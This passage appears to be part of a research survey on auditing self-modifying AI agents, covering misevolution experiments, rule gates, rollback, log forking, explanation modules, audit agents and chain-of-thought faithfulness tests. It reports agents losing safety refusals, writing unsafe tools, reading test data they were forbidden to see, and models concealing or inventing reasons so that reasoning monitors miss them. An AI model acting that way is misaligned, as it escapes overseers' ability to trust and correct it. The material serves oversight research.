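Agents can also become less safe when nobody is testing for safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and examine four ways it could arise.

| Route | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on tasks it had generated itself | Safety scores fell in every model tested |
| Memory | Collected strategies from three rounds of software repair | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
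| Tools | Created a tool, then reused it where security mattered | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models |
| Workflow | Optimised its sequence of steps for coding over 20 rounds | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The tool figure is a failure rate with no earlier version for comparison, so it does not show a decline. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76% of cases, but 76% is the rate for the worst of the eight models.

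The workflow result is a problem for anyone who relies on version histories, because the optimised workflow looks harmless. It makes three independent attempts at a task and then picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request may be the more harmful one. A version history would accurately record the change to the workflow, but a reader would probably approve it. Only a test with harmful requests exposed the problem.

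In one memory experiment, an ordinary log seemed to explain why an agent's policy changed. A simulated customer-service agent worked through 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The log recorded that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Afterwards, the agent behaved as if refunds were the way to earn high ratings.

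People hope an action-reward log will provide this kind of explanation, and this one is plausible. In a separate test, seven models given hand-written memories of past successes responded unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Memories of this kind can therefore cause this kind of behaviour, but the evidence that this particular refund did so is its timing. A stronger test would restart the agent from round 50 several times, each time giving the refund a low rating and letting the agent continue. Editing the finished log would not be enough, because Rege's theorem on replay implies that a different rating could also have changed which later experiences the agent had.

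The log was also more useful because the change was abrupt. In the models that trained on their own tasks, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, and no single log entry accounted for the decline.

### Tracing harm to a change

Two studies from 2026 try to connect later harm to earlier self-modifications. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran personal assistants in pairs. One assistant in each pair could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools, and the other could not change. The self-modifying assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their partners. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while their partners did so in none.

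The zero is due in large part to the design, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the self-modifying assistant would fail and its partner would pass. Across all the candidate tests, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%). Those candidates also came from a search for failures, so neither figure estimates how often such harm would occur in ordinary use. But the difference across all candidates makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a product of selection.

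Tools and reusable skills were the riskiest things to change, with failures in 55.8% of tests. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. A monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning can miss flaws like this, because the reasoning may look harmless even when the tool's code is faulty. One such monitor caught 90.0% of failures from rewritten instructions but only 54.8% of failures from tools. Investigating a tool failure requires the exact version of the tool.

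The paired design shows that self-modification as a whole caused the difference. Das and colleagues point out that to attribute it to one particular change, researchers would need a comparison agent that lacks only that change.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, get closer by controlling what can pass from one task to the next. Their agents save procedures, called skills, in a library. After each task the researchers wipe everything except the library, so any lasting change in behaviour has to come through it. They store every version of the library, every update and the skills the agents retrieved for each task.

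These records separate three steps that a single failure rate would combine. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 then caused harm, even though every request in that session was harmless. An engineer can therefore see whether to work on how an agent writes skills or how it selects them.

Nine of the 21 tasks in each episode were malicious. When Mao and colleagues replaced those nine with harmless tasks, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This intervention on the agents' history is good evidence that the malicious tasks caused most of the harm.

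A skill's history can also help control it. Mao and colleagues built a safeguard that counts, for each skill, the harmful outcomes that occurred while the agent was using it. Without that count, harm on ordinary tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.

### A gate for self-written rules

Most lineages record a change that the agent has already adopted. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, ask for evidence before a change becomes permanent. When an agent's scores stall or drop, the surrounding software alerts it, and the agent writes itself a new rule in plain language. A gate that the agent cannot edit then reruns up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions in which some part of the work went well. All scores run from 0 to 1. The gate keeps the rule if two conditions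 hold:

- In at least one of the failures, the score that the rule is meant to improve rises by 0.05 or more.
- No score in any of the rerun cases falls by 0.05 or more.

This is an intervention rather than a replay in Rege's sense, because the agent acts again under the new rule, though Tayebati and colleagues call it replay.

In 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate decided on about 800 of them by rerunning cases, keeping 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. These were about a third of the 631 rules that fixed their original failure. A log of the reward on the original failure would have shown all 631 as improvements.

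The true share could be higher or lower. Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, and a single drop of 0.05 on one measure is enough for rejection, so some of the 211 rejections are probably false alarms. Nobody measured how often a second rerun would agree with the first. With only two protected cases, the gate must also have missed some damage. On one benchmark, where rerunning a case would have meant rebuilding the whole task environment, the gate only checked whether the failure came back in the next three sessions, and it rejected nothing.

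The system stores the case, the measure and the size of the improvement for every rule it keeps, so an auditor can look up what changed, when, and on what evidence. It is less clear whether the gate also makes agents better. Agents with the full system had higher task-completion scores than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The experiment also didn't include a version that kept every proposed rule, so it can't separate the benefit of the gate from the benefit of writing rules at all.

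Agents could get worse even when there was good evidence for each rule they added. On AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks in simulated applications, agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna began 0.017 ahead of the unmodified agent and finished 0.016 behind it. Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and all of them had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too many to attend to. Either explanation is consistent with the data. A further check reran all the recorded cases under the full set of rules, but it was designed to detect a drop of 0.05 in a single case and could not detect a smaller decline spread over many tasks.

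### Undoing a change

An engineer may not be able to reverse a harmful change using only a record of the change. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new configuration contains only the 60, so someone must have saved the old value and the fact that the setting existed. If the change opened a network connection, there is no old value to restore, and the recovery procedure has to find and close the connection.

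*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires every self-modification to come with two small programs. One saves the information needed for recovery before the change, and the other uses it to restore the earlier state. The system tests the change and the recovery from many starting points, including 40 whose contents the agent never sees. Of these, 20 resemble the ones used in development and 20 differ in structure. Recovery must succeed from at least 19 of the 20 in each group.

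A language model attempted 600 self-modification tasks and produced 478 useful changes. Of these, 197 (41%) failed the recovery test. Conventional repair, in which the model received general error reports and tried again, fixed none of them.

The main obstacle was the set of commands for writing recovery programs, which originally covered settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests. With these commands, even a solver that had privileged information about the system could repair only 48 of the 197 changes. When Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network connections, event handlers and ordered processing steps, the solver repaired 191. The language model repaired 142 of the 143 changes that needed the larger set. For the 48 that the original commands could repair, the model needed more detailed error reports. It repaired 38 of them with those commands once the reports listed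 exactly which parts of the state differed from the original.

These tests reverse a change immediately after the agent makes it, so they provide little evidence about reversing a change that later edits have built on. They also cover only the parts of the system that the researchers modelled, and reversing a change does not undo outside effects such as an email the agent has already sent.

Other agents may also have learned from the change while it was in force. Removing the age rule on Friday would restore the validator but not the cleaner, which would still favour the median at first. The company would have to reset the cleaner's averages too, and would lose anything useful the cleaner had learned since. Undoing the change gets harder after months of operation, when traces of it have spread through many data stores.

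### Forking a run

An experiment can also start from a saved history. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which computes the agent's entire current state from the log, whereas in most agent software the log is a by-product. The log records goals, tool calls, model replies and changes to the agent's own rules as events. Each event includes the name of whatever produced it and a link to the event that triggered it, if there was one.

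ActiveGraph reconstructs a past run by reading the stored replies of models and tools instead of asking for new ones, so it reaches the same state every time. It forks a run by copying the log up to a chosen event, changing something and letting the agent continue live from there. It then lists the differences between the two runs. If an engineer forks a 200-step run at step 150, only the steps from 150 onwards need new model calls.

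Forking could show whether the cleaner would have switched away from estimating ages on Wednesday without the validator's new rule. An experimenter would restore the state after Tuesday's run, block the rule and run Wednesday again. The cleaner would score 0.82 if it tried the median and 0.85 if it estimated the ages. Either score would leave its averages for the two methods at 0.82 and 0.85, so it would continue to favour estimation.

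A second fork could keep the validator's rule and let the cleaner choose again. Nine times in ten, the cleaner would estimate the ages, score 0.90 and favour estimation more strongly than before. Wednesday's switch therefore needed both the rule and an unlucky draw by the cleaner. The links between events would not reveal this, because they record only what triggered each action. For Thursday, they would show that the cleaner acted because a table arrived, but not that it prefers the median because of its averages.

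A single fork is weaker evidence with language models because their outputs vary at random. A fair comparison needs several forks with the change and several without it, like the unchanged reruns in Paliskara and colleagues' study.

Nakajima argues in the ActiveGraph paper that the design would suit self-improving agents but leaves building one to future work, so the paper does not measure any. Its demonstration shows that the logging works. It researches three companies for an investor, using recorded model replies, and produces a log of 671 events from which a reader can trace each claim to its source. The paper also leaves open how to order events when several agents write to the shared record at once, which a group of self-modifying agents would do constantly.

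### A logged moment of adaptation

A log is easier to use if it marks when an agent gave up its old approach. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose log includes such a marker. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to work out which objects switch on a device and by what rule. After the device has come on a certain number of times, the rule changes without notice. A smaller model reads the agent's recent history and rates the evidence that a reliable rule has stopped working on a scale from 0 to 10. If the rating is 6 or higher, the software logs an event, adds an investigation of the rule change to the agent's plan and notifies the agent.

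The researchers counted 136 of these events in five sets of runs. An event preceded every successful adaptation to the new rule, a sensitivity of 100%. A correct answer followed 97.1% of the events overall (the predictive value), with individual sets ranging from 90.5% to 100%. An auditor can therefore find out when the agent revised its view by looking up a time and a rating.

Alderete and colleagues go further and call the event a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for adapting. The results do not support this very well, because agents without the monitor adapted too. In one comparison with an easy new rule, agents with the same plan but no monitor answered correctly in 74 of the 75 runs that continued past the change. At that success rate, a marker placed at random in these runs would also have a predictive value near 99%.

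Removing the monitor is a better test of what it does. When the new rule was harder, 28% of runs without the monitor ended too early for the agent to learn it, compared with 6% of runs with the monitor. Among the remaining runs, accuracy was about the same (93.9% without the monitor and 95.3% with it). The monitor seems to keep the agent investigating longer, without making it much better at finding the answer.

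The marker is easy to interpret partly because the designers wrote all four possible changes of plan in advance, and each could happen only once per run. An agent that writes free-form code can make changes for which no monitor has a predefined label.

### Harm outside the tests and between changes

Even a strict gate would have approved the validator's age rule, because rerunning Monday and Tuesday with the rule in force raises the scores from 0.82 and 0.85 to 0.90 and lowers none. The version history would accurately record the text of the rule, the time, the agent responsible and an improvement of at least 0.05. Somebody would have to read the rule and think about its consequences to discover the harm to the customers left out of the score, or have decided beforehand to measure accuracy for those customers separately.

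Changes are also harder to trace when more than one agent makes them. The family tree of the Darwin Gödel Machine is easy to follow because each version has one parent and differs from it by one edit. In a group, several agents move to new versions at the same time, and a separate tree for each agent does not show which versions worked together. There is little experimental evidence on this problem. Das and colleagues let each assistant change only one kind of component at a time, and none of these studies had two agents rewriting themselves in the same pipeline.

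In the data-preparation example, suppose the company now counts correct predictions for all 1,000 held-back customers, with a removed row counting as a miss. The age rule is still in force, and the validator proposes to drop it. The cleaner, which has had no gaps to fill for weeks, proposes to delete its unused code for estimating ages so that it runs faster. Assume that the cleaner estimates missing ages whenever it can and otherwise uses the median.

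| Age rule | Estimation code | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Kept | 720 |
| Dropped | Kept | 850 |
| In force | Deleted | 720 |
| Dropped | Deleted | 820 |

Both changes pass when each is tested against the other agent's current version. The validator's change adds 130 correct predictions, and the cleaner's loses none. Together they give 820 correct predictions, 30 fewer than the company would expect from the separate tests. Each agent's history is accurate and gives good grounds for its change, but neither history shows the loss, because it occurs only when both changes are in force.

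To find the loss, an investigator needs a run with both changes, runs with each change alone, and a log of which version of every agent took part in each run. This is manageable for two changes, but the GPT-5.6 Luna agent had accumulated 70 rules, which form 2,415 pairs to test, and some conflicts may appear only when three or more rules are combined.

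## Explanation modules and how well people use them

Few people would read the whole record of an agent with 70 rules and hundreds of runs. An explanation module answers a question by selecting part of the record or calculating something from it. If an engineer asks why the cleaner now fills missing ages with the median, four kinds of module could give quite different answers, all of them accurate.

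### Querying the history

The engineer could search the log directly. In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2020) store a system's history in a temporal graph, a database that links goals, measurements, decisions and expected rewards and keeps every past version of them. The user writes a query describing a pattern, and the database returns the moments that match.

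They set out four levels of use. At the forensic level, the software builds the graph from the logs after the system has stopped. At the live level, it adds each step as it happens, so people can ask questions during the run. At the third level, a person or another program uses the history to steer the system, and at the fourth, the system consults its own history when it makes decisions. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues had built the first two. (These levels concern what people do with a history, whereas the five levels of record concern what it contains.)

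The test system simulates copying data between servers. It switches between a network layout that saves energy and one that is more reliable. Because it plans ahead, some of its choices look wrong at first. One query searched for moments when reliability was below target, fell further after a decision, and then rose above its starting point. It found 29 in 2,000 steps. At step 719, for example, the system's estimate of how well it was meeting its reliability goal fell from 0.852 to 0.841, then rose to 0.935 and 0.943.

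Parra-Ullauri and colleagues offer these cases as examples of far-sighted decisions, but the query detects only an order of events. It doesn't check whether reliability would also have recovered under the other layout. A single later step above the starting point is enough for a match, so ordinary fluctuation could account for some of the 29.

In the data-preparation example, the engineer could ask for each method's average score on nights when the table still had gaps. The averages would be 0.82 for the median and 0.85 for estimation, which would show the cleaner's mistake. This query needs a level 2 record, which includes observations, and the engineer must already suspect that the gaps matter. A history query can explain a single choice or a change of policy, but only if the user thinks of the right question.

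Searching the whole history after every step lengthened the simulation from 37.5 to 43.5 minutes. When the software instead marked situations of interest as they occurred, the run took 38.4 minutes, but somebody had to define those situations beforehand. *Event-driven Temporal Models for Explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to reinforcement learning, with simulated drones that serve as mobile base stations. Developers could use it to follow a metric over time and see how it related to others. They could also save memory by storing only the moments that matched chosen patterns. In the example, such a history would include Wednesday's rule only if somebody had listed rule changes among the events to keep.

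### Splitting the score into parts

Reward decomposition divides the reward into named channels. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, use it in a tool called XRL-DINE. For each channel, a separate sub-agent estimates how much of that kind of reward each action will bring in the long run. The system adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total. A chart shows how much each channel contributed. To make the chart easier to read, the tool subtracts the value of the worst action within each channel, leaving only the differences between actions that could affect the choice.

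Their example is a website that can add or remove servers and show or hide optional content. Its reward channels are user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. At one point the agent changed nothing, although the revenue channel favoured adding a server and the cost channel favoured removing one. User satisfaction contributed most to this decision, but changing nothing beat adding a server only because of a small contribution from running costs. A developer who would have preferred the extra server can see which parts of the reward to adjust.

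The company in the data-preparation example could split each night's score into two parts, one for customers with complete rows and one for customers whose age is missing. Each part is the number of correct predictions in that group divided by the total number of rows tested.

| Night | Cleaner's method | From complete rows | From rows with gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Median | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
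| Tuesday | Estimation | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Wednesday | Median | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Thursday | Median | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

When the cleaner chose on Thursday, the median had averaged 0.81 from complete rows and 0.05 from rows with gaps, while estimation had averaged 0.72 and 0.13. The median was ahead by 0.09 on complete rows and behind by 0.08 on rows with gaps. The cleaner therefore preferred the median because of its lead on complete rows, where there are no ages to fill in, which should make any engineer suspicious. This explains Thursday's choice, and comparing the same figures before and after Wednesday's update explains much of the change of policy.

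The explanation works well because the company happened to split the score into the right two parts. If it had split the score by region, the chart would probably have looked normal. For a learner as simple as the cleaner, someone could redo the split later from stored predictions. But Metzger and colleagues' method trains a sub-agent for each channel, so the designers have to choose the channels before they know what will go wrong.

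### Comparing two versions of a policy

*From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover a system's behaviour as a whole. A policy summary is global because it describes what an agent does across many situations. A module can describe a change in a policy by comparing two saved versions and listing the situations in which their actions differ.

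For the cleaner, the list has one entry, the switch to the median after Wednesday's update. The comparison shows what changed and when, but not why. For a larger policy, the module also has to select which differences to show. If it covers only situations that appear in the log, it can miss important behavior, such as how Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs would respond to a price cut that nobody had yet made.

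Summaries written in ordinary language are hard to check. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) turns a text explanation into rules that a computer can follow, then measures how well the rules perform. They perform satisfactorily on certain tasks. This test is useful for filtering out vague explanations, but good performance doesn't prove that the rules match the policy. On Thursday, for example, "always use the median" and "always estimate" would both have scored 0.90. A stricter test would compare the rules' choices with the agent's in each situation.

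### Finding the records behind an update

Of the four kinds of module, only the last was designed to explain how a policy came to change. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, estimate how much each recent record contributed to an update. They work with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning method in which the agent alternates between collecting a batch of experience and training on it. For each batch, the procedure is:

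1. Save the records. Each contains the situation, the action, the reward, the probability the agent gave to that action, and its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's average choice in that situation.
2. Choose a target to explain. This can be the probability of one action in one situation, or a measure of how well the agent does overall.
3. Calculate the direction in which each record pushes the policy's parameters during training, and the direction that would raise the target.
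4. Multiply the two directions together and add up the results over every update that used the record.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, f for the target and L for the training objective:

influence of a record = sum over updates of ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, record)

A positive number means the record pushed the target up, and a negative number means it pushed the target down.

Hu and colleagues used this to find which records harm learning. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, they ran many more trials from the same situations and found that many of the most harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign. A poor move counted as better than average, or a good one as worse.

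They also traced how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or other actions with a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with the agent close behind another vehicle. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise.

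The scores also improve training. When Hu and colleagues dropped harmful records before each update, agents reached the performance of standard training in 20–67% fewer rounds. Dropping records at random made agents worse than standard training, so the benefit came from choosing the right records. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several settings for how many records to drop.

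A score that helps training can still be a poor explanation of what one record did. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score has no clear counterfactual meaning. *RL-IF* tested scores of this type by removing groups of records, retraining, and comparing the measured effects with the predicted ones. On two simulated walking tasks, the rank correlations were only 0.06 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores that account for a record's influence on later rounds reached 0.19 and 0.22. Filtering records with these scores still reduced the experience an agent needed by 42.8% on average, presumably because errors in individual scores matter less when a filter removes many records.

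In the example, the target could be the median's average minus estimation's average. Wednesday's record raised this difference from −0.03 to +0.01, so the module would correctly identify it as the cause of the switch. The record also has the flaw that Hu and colleagues found in harmful records. It makes the median look better than estimation, although estimation would also have scored 0.90 that night. But the module uses only the cleaner's own records, so it would miss the reason for the high reward, which is in the validator's log.

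### Liked, useful and true

People may like an explanation that doesn't help them, and a helpful explanation may misdescribe the policy, so researchers need to test popularity, usefulness and accuracy separately. They can ask people whether they like an explanation, and can test its usefulness by having people predict what an agent will do or look for faults, with and without it. They have to test its accuracy by comparing it with the agent itself, as *RL-IF* does by retraining.

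Even a true explanation can improve one prediction and make another worse. A manager who learns that the median had the higher average reward can predict the cleaner's next choice nine times out of ten, but would probably misjudge how well the median will score once the age rule is gone.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019), an early controlled experiment, scored how well 124 people who were not AI experts understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanation. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. A third saw reward decomposition as bar charts, and a fourth saw both. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. The two explanations give different information, since the maps show what the agent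 responds to and the bars show what it expects to gain.

Metzger and colleagues tested their dashboard on 54 software engineers from universities and industry. The engineers answered eight multiple-choice tasks about why the system was in a certain state, how certain the agent was, and which goal it was pursuing. The researchers measured the share of correct answers and the number of correct answers per minute. They asked separately how useful and easy to use the engineers found the tool, so a dashboard that engineers liked but that misled them would not have counted as a success.

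The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that engineers without the dashboard could only have guessed, which would have made the comparison unfair. Without one, the study can show how well people perform with the tool but not how much the tool helps them. A group with a plain log of situations, actions and rewards would have been a reasonable comparison, and would have tested the claim that such a log is useless. All the tasks concerned 21 time steps after learning had first settled down, so participants never had to work out why the policy had changed.

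### Auditors that answer questions

In the newest studies, the explanation module is a language-model agent that searches the record and answers questions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a directing agent tests hypotheses by giving jobs to other agents. After each job, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the interim results and the draft report. It also keeps every version of the code. These records cover much of level 2 and part of level 4. Audit agents can read and search them without changing them.

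Queen and colleagues tested whether this helps people by planting 36 errors in a paper the system had produced about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They left out errors that were very easy or almost impossible to find. They then randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to two groups and gave each researcher an hour to review the paper.

| | Paper and code only | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
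|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many valid errors. That ratio is fragile because the first group found only one planted error in total, and finding a second would have cut it to seven. The advantage looks large even for a small study, but its cause is unclear. The first group had no checkpoints and was forbidden to use any AI tools, so the difference could come from the checkpoints, the AI assistant, or both. A third group with an ordinary coding assistant and no checkpoints would help separate the two effects.

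Reviewers with an audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors. The 19 reports that matched no planted error may include real flaws in the original paper as well as false alarms. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew it when the participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

A second experiment, without human reviewers, better isolates the value of the record. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, falsified 25 of them, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone.

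An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67. The low score without the record therefore suggests that the auditor was cautious, because it could answer "uncertain", which counted as not flagging the claim. With the record, the auditor could confirm which claims were false.

The same auditor did less well with the records of two other research systems, partly because of how those records were organised. In one, a report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file that the relevant summary only pointed to. In the other, all three auditors missed that the report had left out a warning about reusing test data, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. The false claims were not identical across the three systems, but auditors still did better with DiscoveryAgent's records after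 an adjustment for difficulty.

Half of the claims in this benchmark were false. Errors should be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of an auditor's flags would be false alarms. *YouRA* (2026) gives some idea of that share, since people checked 270 problems that an automated auditor had flagged in papers written by three AI systems and confirmed 203 (75%). They confirmed 92 of 102 flags for invented methods, but only 32 of 62 for supposedly nonexistent citations.

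An audit agent also helped to trace and reverse a real fault. It found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for the protein task, which it was not supposed to see, and identified the research round in which this happened. Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, tightened the restrictions and continued.

A stored history can also be useful without an AI auditor. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a study of a wiki shared by people and language-model agents, describes a researcher who rechecked two experiments, each reported as answering 20 of 20 questions. The wiki had kept the details of every answer, so the researcher didn't need to rerun anything. Only 14 answers in the first experiment and 12 in the second rested on evidence. After a fix, both experiments reached 18. This is one case with no comparison group, but the correction would have been harder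 with only the totals.

### Several agents learning at once

Few studies have tested these modules on several agents that learn at the same time. Each of Hu and colleagues' experiments has only one learning agent. Metzger and colleagues' system has several sub-agents, but they jointly choose one action. DiscoveryAgent is a team whose memory and code grow from round to round, but it doesn't retrain its language models on rewards.

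*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest among policy summaries. Its method stores the action sequences of several agents as episodes and groups them into high-level strategies. From these, an engineer can see what a team is doing. To explain why the cleaner changed, a module would also have to connect the cleaner's update to the validator's rule.

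*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) traces links of that kind between agents, though its agents do not learn from rewards either. A scientist and a team of language-model agents ran three sets of X-ray experiments. An audit agent then used all their messages to reconstruct who had proposed, decided and corrected what. It counted a link between two messages only if at least two of three AI verifiers agreed, and human annotators also checked samples by labelling them. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, and 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant.

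A log of each agent's actions would not show most of these connections. Luthra and colleagues note that conventional experimental records capture actions and outputs but leave out the deliberation behind them. A similar audit of the validator and the cleaner would work only if they exchanged messages about the age rule. In the example they exchange no messages, and their only link is the table that one passes to the other.

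## Tests of stated reasons and of inspecting model internals

Language-model agents usually write out some reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and a log can keep it beside each action. Suppose the validator in the data-preparation example is a language model, and on Wednesday it wrote that rows without an age are unreliable and should be removed. The log then contains a possible reason for the rule, which the version history could not provide, but the validator may also have been responding to something it did not write down, such as the rule's effect on the score. Reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the decision.

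### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers need cases in which they know the real cause of a model's answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint is the likely cause. They then count how often the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

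Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Another of Anthropic's experiments bears more directly on why a policy changed. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but Young reports that they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that the models often invented arguments for the wrong answer instead. An action-reward log that included the prompts would have been a better guide than the stated reasons, because it would have shown that hinted answers were rewarded.

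Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their cases. A model's training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

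An investigator whose log contains only final answers would miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. Keywords are weak evidence for that, since a model can repeat a hint without using it, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

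Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model says that river A is longer than river B, then says that B is longer when the question is reversed, and argues plausibly both times, at least one of the arguments did not determine the answer. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves less often, but still did so.

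### Leaving out a reason and inventing one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses omitting an influence with writing something false. A language model computes many things in parallel, so any readable account of its reasoning has to leave some of them out.

Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test from three small models and checked it in two other ways. In one check, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using what it wrote. In the other, they trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning and looked at whether its answer changed. For some models, one of these checks classed at least half of the failed cases as faithful. They also found that a hint can change the written steps, and through them the answer, even when the text never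 mentions the hint.

Their remaining argument is weaker. They sampled the reasoning many times and measured the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% for one model. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and the log of a real incident usually contains only one attempt. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance when hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

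Reasoning that omits some steps but invents none can still show an investigator part of what led to an action. But a company would need to know that nothing else mattered before accepting the validator's explanation, and incomplete reasoning can't establish that.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can easily use a professor's hint without writing anything down, so the hint's absence from the text may be weak evidence about more complicated plans. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to each answer. Some clues were obvious, while others were puzzles that the models could solve only by reasoning in writing.

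Among 21,272 runs with the hard clues, METR found three in which the model's reasoning plausibly contained neither the steps for working out the clue nor any mention of using it. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, and when METR counted only explicit mentions, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. But a reader may not need an explicit mention if the steps are there. Another model, given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that did not, so if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four flags in five would be false alarms. METR also needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, and that prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often.

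In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) reply that written reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit something that influenced it. They gave models descriptions of patients who each had one of ten thyroid conditions. They counted reasoning as necessary when a model forced to answer immediately gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Then they removed one fact about the patient, sampled the reasoning at least a thousand times with and without that fact, and compared how often the diagnosis was correct.

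The same calculation would work for the validator. Suppose engineers rerun Wednesday many times. The validator adds the age rule in 60% of runs when its prompt includes recent scores, and in 20% when it does not. The formula is:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the factor − rate without it) / rate with the factor

Here the calculation gives (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60, so the scores influenced at least two thirds of the runs in which the validator added the rule. If the validator's reasoning cites the scores in only 10% of those runs, it usually leaves out an influence that mattered. The two-thirds estimate assumes that showing the scores does not make the validator more likely to add the rule for unrelated reasons. An engineer can't use the calculation to determine whether the scores influenced the run that actually happened.

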